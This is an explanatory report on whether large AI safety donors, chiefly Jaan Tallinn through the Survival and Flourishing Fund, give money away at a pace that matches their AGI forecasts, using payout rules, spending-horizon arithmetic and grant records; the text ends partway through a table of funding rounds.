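# How the largest AI safety donors forecast AGI and how fast they give their money away

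## How a forecast of AGI can be compared with a pace of giving

For most of its history, work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, has depended on money from a few people. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, an outside adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directs most of that money. Other large donors have included Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX; Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain; and Elon Musk. The newest donors are founders and employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic, who have promised to give away part of their shares.

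Several of these people have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, may be only years away. If AGI will soon settle how the future goes, or make money useless, then money still held by a foundation when it arrives seems wasted. *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, a forum post from early 2025, argues that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) comes soon, its author will not be around to help anyone in 2040 if it goes horribly, and nobody will need the help very badly if it goes wonderfully. It concludes that gifts to global health are better made now. Donors to AI safety have a further reason to hurry, since most of their grants are meant to influence how people build AGI and so have to be made before it is built.

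One reply to the post was that the outcomes may not be binary. AI could displace almost all human labour, and the wealth people held beforehand might then matter more than it does today. So a forecast that AGI is near is not enough to show that donors should spend now.

### Terms, and the 5% rule

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally with probabilities. Coefficient Giving prefers to talk about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive may not apply to AGI.

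A pledge is a public promise to give. A commitment assigns an amount to a recipient or a purpose, and a disbursement is money the donor has paid. For example, KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. This is a pledge, and charities can't spend it until the founders turn it into grants. Giving pace is the share of available assets that a donor pays out in a year. Spending down means giving until no assets are left, either by a chosen date or within the donor's lifetime.

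US law requires private foundations to spend at least about 5% of their endowments each year. *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, from the Council on Foundations, explains how to work out the exact minimum. The foundation averages the market value of its investments over twelve months, subtracts 1.5% for cash it needs for its work, multiplies by 5%, and subtracts the excise tax it paid on investment income. A foundation with average assets of $1 million and a $1,000 tax bill must therefore spend $48,250, or 4.825%. Grants and reasonable administrative costs both count towards the minimum. The penalty is 30% of any shortfall.

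One calendar year of low spending by a foundation is weak evidence of how fast it gives, because it has until the end of the following tax year to meet each year's minimum and can carry any excess forward for five years. In an example from the US tax agency, the IRS, a foundation that owes $100 a year spends nothing in its first year, $100 in its second and $250 in its third, and by then it has caught up with $50 to spare.

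The rule also covers only what the foundation holds, so a founder's personal shares have no minimum payout. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants, are also exempt from some of the restrictions on foundations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022). On average these funds pay out faster than foundations (23.8% of assets a year against about 8%), although the economist James Andreoni and the lawyer Ray Madoff have argued that the 23.8% figure overstates how much reaches charities.

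A foundation whose investments earn 7% a year can give away the legal minimum indefinitely and still grow, so meeting the minimum is not evidence that a donor expects AGI soon.

### What counted as a short timeline in late 2026

Several forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026 in response to a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best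 human team in the world without AI.

Their second milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, is closer to AGI as defined above. They gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition matters for donors who are paying people to bring about a slowdown.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that Legg gave even odds of reaching it by that year. In Legg's view, full AGI, which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years after minimal AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three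 Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years.

Not everyone agrees. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of experts and practised forecasters in April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which requires AGI to beat the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel also answered before the METR report came out. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions to that report, includes many sceptics as well as people who had moved their dates forward.

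In late 2026, a short timeline meant roughly one to three years, but the phrase used to cover longer waits. In October 2022, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) used a median of 2030, more than seven years away, as its short case. A donor's giving in 2022 therefore has to be compared with what that donor expected in 2022, not with later forecasts.

### How long the money lasts

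Suppose a donor has assets A and gives a fixed amount G every year, while whatever remains earns a return r. At the start the assets grow by rA a year and shrink by G. If G is no more than rA, the returns cover the giving and the money never runs out. If G is larger, the assets fall, slowly at first and then faster, because less and less is left to earn a return. They reach zero after

T = −ln(1 − rA/G) / r years,

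where ln is the natural logarithm. T is the implied horizon, the number of years until the money runs out if the present giving continues. With no return at all, it is simply A divided by G.

A fund of $1 billion that earns 7% makes $70 million in the first year. A donor who gives $50 million a year, about the legal minimum for a foundation of that size, never exhausts it. At $200 million a year, rA/G is 0.35, so the horizon is −ln(1 − 0.35)/0.07, or about 6.2 years. The table shows how much the horizon depends on the return.

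| Yearly giving from $1 billion | No return | 7% return | 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 years | never runs out | never runs out |
| $100 million | 10 years | 17.2 years | never runs out |
| $200 million | 5 years | 6.2 years | never runs out |
| $300 million | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 5.5 years |
| $500 million | 2 years | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |

Fast giving leaves little time for returns to accumulate, so the bottom row hardly changes. In the middle rows, the answer depends on the return, and there is no agreed figure for donors with large stakes in AI. A commenter on Michael Dickens's *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) suggested that funds which bet on AI might return 50–100% a year. Dickens, who writes about effective giving and generally assumes 5% after inflation, answered that a few years of spectacular returns are no reason to expect more.

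The formula also shows how much the donor has to give each year to empty the fund in a given time. At a 7% return, that is about $237 million a year to empty it in five years, or about $536 million a year to empty it in two.

Some plans set spending as a share of whatever is left. A constant share never brings the balance quite to zero, so it is more useful to measure how long the plan takes to spend most of the money. Spending 90% in five years with no investment return requires a continuous rate of ln(10)/5, or about 46% of remaining assets a year. Because the balance falls throughout the year, this amounts to paying out about 37% of what the fund holds each 1 January.

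### What pace a short timeline would justify

This arithmetic doesn't show how fast a donor ought to spend. Dickens offers the simplest way to turn a forecast into a yearly sum. He assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, when AI transforms everything, and that if the date were known, equal yearly gifts would be a sensible compromise, because early gifts can compound and later ones benefit from better information. A donor who is sure the singularity is five years away gives 20% of starting wealth a year, and one who is sure it is ten years away gives 10%. A donor who thinks the two dates are equally likely puts half the money on each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. Using a full probability distribution with a median of seven years, Dickens gets about 20% of starting wealth a year at first and smaller amounts later.

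In the two-date case, the donor has given away 75% of the fortune by the end of year five. If AGI arrives then, a quarter is left even though the donor followed the forecast exactly, so a sensible plan under uncertainty can leave some money unspent.

Cook and Corlouer built a more elaborate model. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. Both add to a stock of "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Unspent money grows, and extra spending in any one year buys less and less. The model then finds the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success. These are the approximate average shares of capital to spend each year up to 2030:

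| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The modellers put actual spending at the time at 3% at most. The best rate is higher in every cell, but the loss from spending too slowly varies widely. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule did 39.3% better with a median AGI forecast of 2030 and medium difficulty, but only 1.55% better with a median of 2050 and a hard problem. The inputs are the modellers' own guesses, including that available capital grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over a decade. A single donor's pace can also reasonably differ from that of the whole community, since one person may hold back because others are spending or hurry because they are not.

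Both models treat the arrival of AGI as the end of useful spending, or close to it. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, dispute this. In its July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discussed the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. On this view, a donor who takes the prospect seriously can expect investments to return perhaps 10 to 100 times their value, and by then AI workers will have removed the hiring bottleneck that keeps charities from growing quickly. They also discussed the risks, including that an influx of new money could crowd out the savers and that donors' values could drift while they wait.

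MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give away 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, argued for 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, mainly because future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. If AI shares rise tenfold, everyone's giving rises with them, so waiting does not increase a donor's share of the total. It added that new organisations need time to become established, whatever their budget. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went further in a passage that a commenter quoted beneath *Contra MacAskill*, arguing that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend down as quickly as possible.

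MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.4% of assets a year, and Manifund's to between about 9% and 14%, if the giving is spread evenly over the roughly three and a half years to the end of 2029 and returns are ignored. Even Manifund's figure would leave at least half the money unspent at the start of 2030. People who take near-term AGI very seriously therefore differ by a factor of six to ten on how fast to give, and giving slowly does not by itself contradict a short timeline.

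### Three tests

The sections on individual donors use three tests, called LEVEL, CHANGE and REASONS.

LEVEL tests whether the implied horizon falls near the donor's forecast date for AGI. A donor who expects AGI in four years and whose money would last six passes comfortably, because the return alone can change the horizon considerably, but a donor with the same forecast whose fortune will never run out fails. A moderate gap is only weak evidence of a mismatch, since a careful donor may plan to have something left.

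CHANGE measures whether giving rises after a donor's forecast shortens. It compares each donor only with their own past, so it doesn't depend on what the correct pace is. Both the dollar total and the pace have to rise. If a donor's shares double in value and the donor then gives twice as much, the pace has not changed.

The change in forecast also has to be large. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), a follow-up to the 2022 model, estimates that a funder who moves from near-certainty in medium timelines to near-certainty in short ones, and spends accordingly, does 40% better, while small shifts in credence are worth little. Forecasts can also change faster than any grantmaker can respond. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers went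 from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and the big jump came in November. No yearly giving total could show that sequence, and we can learn almost nothing from donors' 2026 payouts about how they reacted to the November forecasts.

REASONS is whether the donor names timelines as a cause of the pace. Giving can speed up for other reasons. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for faster grants, bases much of its case on the American election calendar. Giving can also slow down because too few projects clear the funding bar, the minimum good per dollar that a grant must promise. Donors may also adjust to what they expect others to give, and one commenter on Dickens's model wrote that the prospect of other people's money strongly influenced their own donations.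 *Slow Philanthropy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, observes that very rich people in general give more slowly than they say they want to, so a slow pace can be explained without AI. The stated reason must also come from the donor. When Coefficient Giving explains a grant by its view of timelines, that is evidence about the adviser, and Moskovitz and Tuna may or may not share the view.

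### Weak points in the data

The least reliable number is A. Outsiders estimate a donor's net worth from share prices and guesses about private holdings, and seldom know how much the donor means to give away or how much of that is for AI safety. Much of the wealth may also be hard to sell. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) described a possible $40 billion a year in new funding that depended on two companies' stock market listings.

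A change in the value of a donor's assets can also change the implied horizon, even if the donor's AGI forecast stays the same. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years. If the $1 billion fund above lost that much and its owner kept giving $200 million a year, the implied horizon would drop from 6.2 years to about one. If the fund tripled instead, the same giving would never exhaust it.

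Payments also lag behind decisions. A foundation may announce a large grant in one year and pay it over the next three, so its commitments and disbursements for the same year can differ widely. If the foundation changes its mind about how much to give, its payments may not reflect the change for a year or more.

The forecasts are often the vaguest part of the comparison, because few donors give probabilities. A remark that AGI "could be five years away" is compatible with very different plans. If a donor means there is a 20% chance that AGI is five years away and an 80% chance that it is thirty years away, Dickens's method of splitting the money has them give about 7% of their starting wealth a year for the first five years. If the odds are reversed, the figure is about 17%.

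## Jaan Tallinn's forecasts, his five-year pledge and his lack of an end plan

Jaan Tallinn has worked on AI risk since 2009 and talks about it often, but he seems never to have published a probability distribution, or even a median year, for the arrival of AGI. From 2020 to 2024, his giving followed a public pledge that set a minimum for each year, and every spring he reported how much he had given.

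Tallinn came to the subject through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. While still at Skype and looking for something to do next, he found Yudkowsky's essays, about a thousand by his count, and wrote software to put them in order. The two met in 2009. Tallinn said in an April 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he came away convinced that this would be the most important topic in the world. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

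### When he expects AGI

The earliest clear sign of Tallinn's timelines seems to be a second-hand summary from spring 2024. Hsu opened an earlier interview by saying that the two of them had just agreed off air that AGI could be years rather than decades away, and asked how Tallinn felt about that. Tallinn said "anxious" and did not dispute the summary. He added that AI was already reaching the low end of AGI definitions and that people were moving the goalposts. He thought the main ability AI still lacked was long-term planning.

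In late April 2026 an interviewer on the same podcast asked Tallinn for his timelines. He said they were "highly uncertain", and that the weakest claim he could make was "probably years, not decades". He was not 90% sure of any claim about timing. He mostly deferred to the "AI 2027" scenario and to others in the community who study the question.

"Probably" is stronger than the "could be" of 2024, but neither Tallinn nor the interviewer said what event they were forecasting. Much of the conversation was about "self-sustaining AI", by which Tallinn means AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. This is more demanding than AGI, since a system that could do all human intellectual work might still need people to build its data centres.

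Tallinn has deferred to the AI 2027 group, whose forecast changes over time. The group brought its dates forward early in 2026 and again, by much more, in November. If he still defers to them, his own timeline shortened in November without any announcement. He also funds the group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published grant list includes $1.3 million from Tallinn to the AI Futures Project in 2026. His agreement with the group is good evidence of what he believes, but it adds little to the case that the group is right.

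Asked whether AI needed breakthroughs beyond transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, Tallinn said he would bet on transformers and saw no sign of progress stopping. He also mentioned that the war in Iran, which had disrupted energy supplies and plans for data centres in the Middle East, might slow AI down, as might Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. He gave no estimate in months or years for any of this.

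### How dangerous he thinks it is

Tallinn is more definite about the danger. In a Fortune profile, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about that threat. In spring 2024 he told Hsu that frontier AI experiments were "completely reckless". In May 2024 he replied to a reader's comment on *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) that the top priority should be to slow down "the extinction race", and quickly.

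In April 2026 Tallinn declined to give an interviewer an overall probability of doom, because he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy or sabotage his own efforts. But he said that if he gave up on AI risk completely and spent his time dancing, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something".

Tallinn gave no period for this forecast, and it describes a world in which he has stopped trying, so it is not a forecast of imminent catastrophe, though people could easily take it for one. It is compatible with AGI in three years or in thirty. That timing matters a great deal for how fast a donor gives, because someone who expects a very dangerous AGI in 2060 has reason to fund decades of research, while someone who expects a moderately dangerous one in 2028 has reason to spend now.

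The open letters he has backed don't give a date either. The Future of Life Institute initiated two of them. The first, in 2023, called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. The second, in 2025, said companies should not rush to build superintelligence without wide agreement from scientists and the public. Tallinn did not explain the six months to Hsu as an estimate of how much time was left, but said that after some internal debate the organisers included a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention.

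### What he wants the money to do

Tallinn publishes a list of priorities on his website. When Hsu asked him in spring 2024 what would have happened in the best version of the next five years, he read out the six items then on it:

- Data-centre certifications. Companies would train frontier AI only in data centres with certified safeguards, ideally built into the hardware.
- Speed limits on how fast AI systems run, since they could potentially think a million times faster than people.
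- Liability laws that pass responsibility for harm back to the point where it is easiest to fix the problem.
- Labelling requirements, so that nobody mistakes the output of an AI for that of a person. Tallinn called this the easiest of the six.
- Veto committees, which he described only as a more complicated idea about governance.
- Global off-switches. One version would use chips that shut down unless they keep receiving signed codes.

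Most of these priorities are ways to slow AI down or keep control of it. They fit a short timeline well because a donor would have to secure them before AGI arrived, but they don't specify how much to spend each year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also tells the assessors who choose its grants that they are free to support work outside Tallinn's priorities, and they sometimes do.

Tallinn has changed his strategy twice in recent years. In the 2024 interview he said he was switching from funding safety research, which he had done for more than a decade, to "more direct action" such as backing legislation or groups working on mathematically provable safety. He told Hsu that by April 2026 work with legislators had made little progress under the current US administration, so he was turning to building popular demand for rules. He did not connect either change to a shorter AGI timeline.

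### The pledge in ether

Tallinn announced his pledge in 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* is a single sentence linking to a page with his policies and "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024". The commitment was in ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and it worked like this:

1. At the end of each calendar year, take the lowest price that ether reached during the year.
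2. Multiply it by 20,000. The result is the minimum for that year in dollars.
3. Compare it with the year's endpoint grants, Tallinn's term for money that reaches the organisation doing the work, as opposed to an intermediary that will pass it on.

In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so the minimum for 20,000 was about $14.4 million. Tallinn reported $22 million of endpoint grants. He noted that $1.9 million of this had gone to organisations that make grants themselves, so some of it probably should not count. Excluding the full $1.9 million, he gave about $20 million.

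In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so the minimum was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in endpoint grants and a further $2 million spent on administration and software. The table gives all five years.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum | Endpoint grants | Grants as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $108 (implied) | about $2.2 million (implied) | $4.3 million | about 2 |
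| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0 million | $51 million | 1.2 |
| Total | | about $102 million | about $144 million | 1.4 |

The first row is partly a reconstruction, because *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* reports only that he gave $4.3 million and beat his minimum by a factor of about two. The figures for 2022 come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*. The last two years are slightly inconsistent, because the $44 million for 2023 includes software and administration. Without them, the total is $43.2 million.

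Basing the pledge on the year's lowest ether price was cautious. Anyone who began the year with 20,000 ether could sell them on any day and raise at least the pledged amount. That amount could also only fall as the year went on, so if by June Tallinn had given the value of 20,000 ether at the lowest price so far, he had met the commitment for the whole year.

Setting the pledge in ether was riskier for the recipients, since a crash in its price would have cut the minimum by the same proportion. But the price rose, and the dollar value of the 20,000 ether Tallinn promised each year went from about $2 million in 2020 to $42 million in 2024.

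This calculation uses only a fixed number of coins and a market price, so it would have produced the same minimum whether Tallinn expected AGI in 2025 or 2100. The number of coins did not rise towards the end of the five years, as it might have if he had wanted to spend more as AGI came closer. The pledge was also not a share of his wealth, so it could not work as a plan to spend that wealth down.

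Tallinn gave more than the minimum every year, and the rule can't explain the excess. But between 2021 and 2024 his annual giving rose by 132% in dollars, while ether's lowest price for the year rose by 192%. Valued at each year's lowest price, his grants came to about 31,000 ether in 2021, 23,000 in 2022, 37,000 in 2023 and 24,000 in 2024. The rise in ether's price would account for the whole increase in dollars, so the dollar totals alone don't show that he was speeding up as AGI approached.

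### Giving since the pledge ended

When Tallinn reported his 2024 results in April 2025, he wrote that he had completed the pledge but would continue his philanthropy. He had already made more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and had pledged at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The round turned out to be much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million of Tallinn's money, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Adding the first-quarter grants brings the known total for 2025 to at most about $39 million. This isn't directly comparable with the $51 million for 2024, because Tallinn also makes grants outside the fund's rounds.

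The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its original estimate, but this time Moskovitz was also a funder. The grants on the fund's published list add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and about $29 million from Moskovitz. About $9 million of Tallinn's share appears to be promises to match other people's donations, so he may not have to pay all of it. Tallinn wrote that he introduced matching to encourage applicants to raise money more widely, because the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested".

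Tallinn has also made some smaller commitments. The fund planned three themed rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with Tallinn as the funder, and estimated $2–4 million for each. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting frontier AI companies to inspect one another's security, and up to $5 million more if other funders contribute.

Tallinn published each of his five yearly overviews in April or May of the following year, so one for 2025 was due in spring 2026, but none seems to be available. He also does not appear to have set a new yearly minimum or promised to give away a particular share of his fortune in his lifetime. Now that the pledge is over, he has no known public obligation to give at any particular pace.

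### "No plan"

In April 2025, a reader commenting on the 2024 overview asked Tallinn whether he had a "giving end game plan in light of your timelines".

Tallinn answered "no plan". He explained that his timelines were "quite uncertain" and that even if he knew for sure that money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

Better forecasts could weaken Tallinn's first reason, his uncertainty about when AGI will come. They wouldn't remove the second, because he was saying that even a perfect forecast would leave him without an obvious way to use the money.

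In his May 2024 comment about the extinction race, Tallinn wrote that "sign uncertainties" were so common that interventions he could confidently call net positive were "surprisingly rare". By sign uncertainty he means not knowing whether a project does more good than harm. In April 2026, he told another interviewer on the podcast that much of the safety community's technical research had ended up helping to make AI more capable. He said a donor can be fairly sure of having an effect but much less sure that it will be a good one.

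### The three tests

LEVEL requires an estimate of Tallinn's wealth, and the available ones are poor. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives a public estimate of $900 million to $1 billion from 2019, which leaves out later gains on his cryptocurrency and his Anthropic shares. It puts the current figure at "likely $3-10B+". At the April 2026 interview, Hsu said he had asked an AI what Tallinn's stake in Anthropic was worth and got an answer of about $10 billion, which he warned could be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it.

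The table sets his 2024 grants of $51 million against three possible fortunes. The last column uses a 7% return.

| Assets | Share given in 2024 | Years until the money runs out, with no return | Yearly giving needed to empty the fund in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5.1% | 20 | $237 million |
| $3 billion | 1.7% | 59 | $711 million |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 196 | $2.4 billion |

At a 7% return, Tallinn could give $51 million a year forever without exhausting even the smallest of these fortunes. He therefore fails the test by a wide margin, even if "years, not decades" means a full ten years, which is a generous reading. At that return, his giving would use up the money in ten years only if he had set aside about $370 million for it. He may have done so, since he has never said publicly how much he intends to give, and he may be unable to sell much of his wealth quickly. But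 that would mean he plans to keep most of his fortune or has other uses for it.

To give away a $3 billion fortune in five years, Tallinn would have to give about fourteen times as much each year as he gave in 2024. In April 2026 he guessed that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, so giving at that rate would raise the field's budget by more than 70%.

CHANGE is harder to judge, since Tallinn has never announced a change in his forecast. If he did respond to a shorter timeline, he most likely did so in 2023, when his grants nearly doubled from $23 million to $44 million while ether's lowest price of the year rose by only 20%. OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring, and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter soon afterwards. But the increase could also be a response to the collapse of FTX in November 2022, which had removed another large donor. The accounts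 may also be uneven from year to year. In April 2022, Tallinn mentioned a substantial charitable project that was missing from his 2021 figures and that he might report retroactively.

Tallinn's giving has shown little sign of accelerating since 2024. He contributed about $35 million to the main round in 2025 and about $34 million in 2026, while the forecasters he defers to moved their AGI dates earlier. If his Anthropic shares have risen with the company's value, he is probably giving away a smaller fraction of his wealth each year.

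When Tallinn was asked whether his timelines shaped an end plan for his giving, he replied that he had no such plan. The closest he has come to citing urgency is his call to slow the AI race "quickly", but that was about what the world should do first. He has not publicly given urgency as a reason to spend his own money faster.

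## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns Tallinn's budget into grants

Jaan Tallinn lets other people choose many of his grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises their work, and its procedures affect how much he gives each year and how long charities wait for the money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded, so its starting money came indirectly from him. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded the charity, set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped design its grantmaking method. The fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then make the grants. It has its own donor-advised fund, which paid for some of the earliest grants, but Tallinn has since supplied most of the money directly,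 so the fund has no implied horizon separate from his.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warned that some recommendations might not become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or time-consuming to arrange. The announced totals are therefore closer to commitments than to payments.

### The S-process

The fund's main method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". In 2025, twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, took part in a single round. It worked roughly like this:

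1. Each evaluator drew a marginal utility curve for each applicant. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has.
2. The evaluators discussed the applicants and revised their curves.
3. Tallinn drew a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he valued letting that person direct the next dollar.
4. The software used all these curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and produced an amount for each applicant.
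5. Tallinn made some final adjustments.

The software also created an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight. This evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of the recommendations. Tallinn isn't bound by the results and can make grants that the process did not endorse.

A simplified example has one funder with $1 million, two evaluators, Ada and Ben, and three applicants. The table shows the value each evaluator puts on an applicant's first dollar. Each value falls by 2 points for every $100,000 the applicant receives from anyone, until it reaches zero.

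| Evaluator | Research lab | Policy group | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The funder trusts Ada more than Ben. The first dollar Ada directs is worth 10 points to the funder, and the first dollar Ben directs is worth 6. Each value falls by 1 point for every $100,000 that evaluator directs.

Suppose the software hands out the money in small slices, giving each slice to the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point. Ada directs the first $400,000, which lowers her value to the funder to 6, the same as Ben's. They share the other $600,000 equally, so Ada directs $700,000 in all and Ben $300,000.

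Ada gives her first $200,000 to the lab. She then considers the lab and the policy group equally good uses of money, so she splits her remaining $500,000 evenly between them. Ben gives everything to the fellowship, which he rates above the policy group throughout. The lab ends up with $450,000, the policy group with $250,000 and the fellowship with $300,000.

The policy group gets the least, although it is the only applicant that both evaluators value. The fund designed the real process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025 it recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two evaluators publicly disendorsed the grant.

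The same example shows how a forecast of AGI could change the size of a round. Once the funder has spent $1 million, the next dollar given through either evaluator is worth 3 points to it. If the funder thought a dollar saved for later was worth 4 points, it would make sense to stop at $800,000. If AGI then seemed closer, and that lowered the value of a saved dollar to 3 points, the funder would spend the whole $1 million, even if its opinion of the applicants stayed the same. Tallinn could make this comparison when he adjusts the final amounts, but he has not said that he does.

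The evaluators' timelines can also affect the grants. Someone who expects AGI in two years will probably place a low value on funding a project that needs ten years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write the "AI 2027" scenario, among that year's evaluators. The mix of grants in a round is therefore weak evidence of what Tallinn expects.

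### How long the money takes

A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes about six to eight months, and the fund pays the grants after it announces the recommendations. For the main round of 2026, it set an application deadline of 22 April and planned to announce results in September and pay before the end of the year. For someone who expects AGI in one to three years, a round takes between a sixth and two-thirds of the time left.

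The fund ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has run one main round a year since. If the next round follows the same calendar, a charity that missed the April 2026 deadline will wait almost a year and a half for a result.

The fund uses speculation grants to get around this delay. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people, called speculators, who can approve grants at any time of year. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Applicants also need a speculation grant to guarantee that the fund will consider them in the next round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

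If the round later recommends more than the charity has already received from speculators, the charity gets the difference; otherwise, it keeps what it has. In 2025, for example, the Secure AI Project kept the $520,000 it had received from speculators, although the round would have given it only $383,000.

By the time the fund announced its 2025 recommendations, it had paid out $6.74 million in speculation grants, about 19% of the money it expected to distribute. Most of these grants were under $100,000. They let charities start work sooner, but charities still had to wait for the round to get most of the money.

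Matching pledges, which the fund introduced in 2025, can slow payments. Tallinn promises money that a charity can collect only if it raises donations elsewhere. The charity chooses a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. Charities that opt for matching get a boost in the evaluation because the software accounts for the outside money.

The matching terms vary a lot. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million by the end of September 2026 to collect its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation needed to raise only $90,000 to collect $270,000. The charities together had to raise about $15.4 million to collect all $8.83 million on the fund's list of 2025 pledges. About $7 million of the pledges had deadlines in 2026, so charities may have received much of the pledged money in the year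 after the round, if at all.

The pledges may still increase the total that charities receive, because they give other donors a reason to contribute. But a donor who mainly wanted to spend quickly would not make a quarter of a round depend on other donors' contributions.

The Initiative Committee, which started in 2024, needs no applications and can approach charities directly, so it doesn't have to wait for a funding round. Longterm Wiki describes it as a small group made up of Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. Its listed grants for 2024 total about $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a project called Safe AI for Humanity.

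### What each round paid

Most of the figures below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The last column is the total of the grants listed under donors other than Tallinn in the fund's published list. The first round's result is also a total of listed grants.

| Round | Advance estimate | Result | From other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | none found | $0.88 million | none listed |
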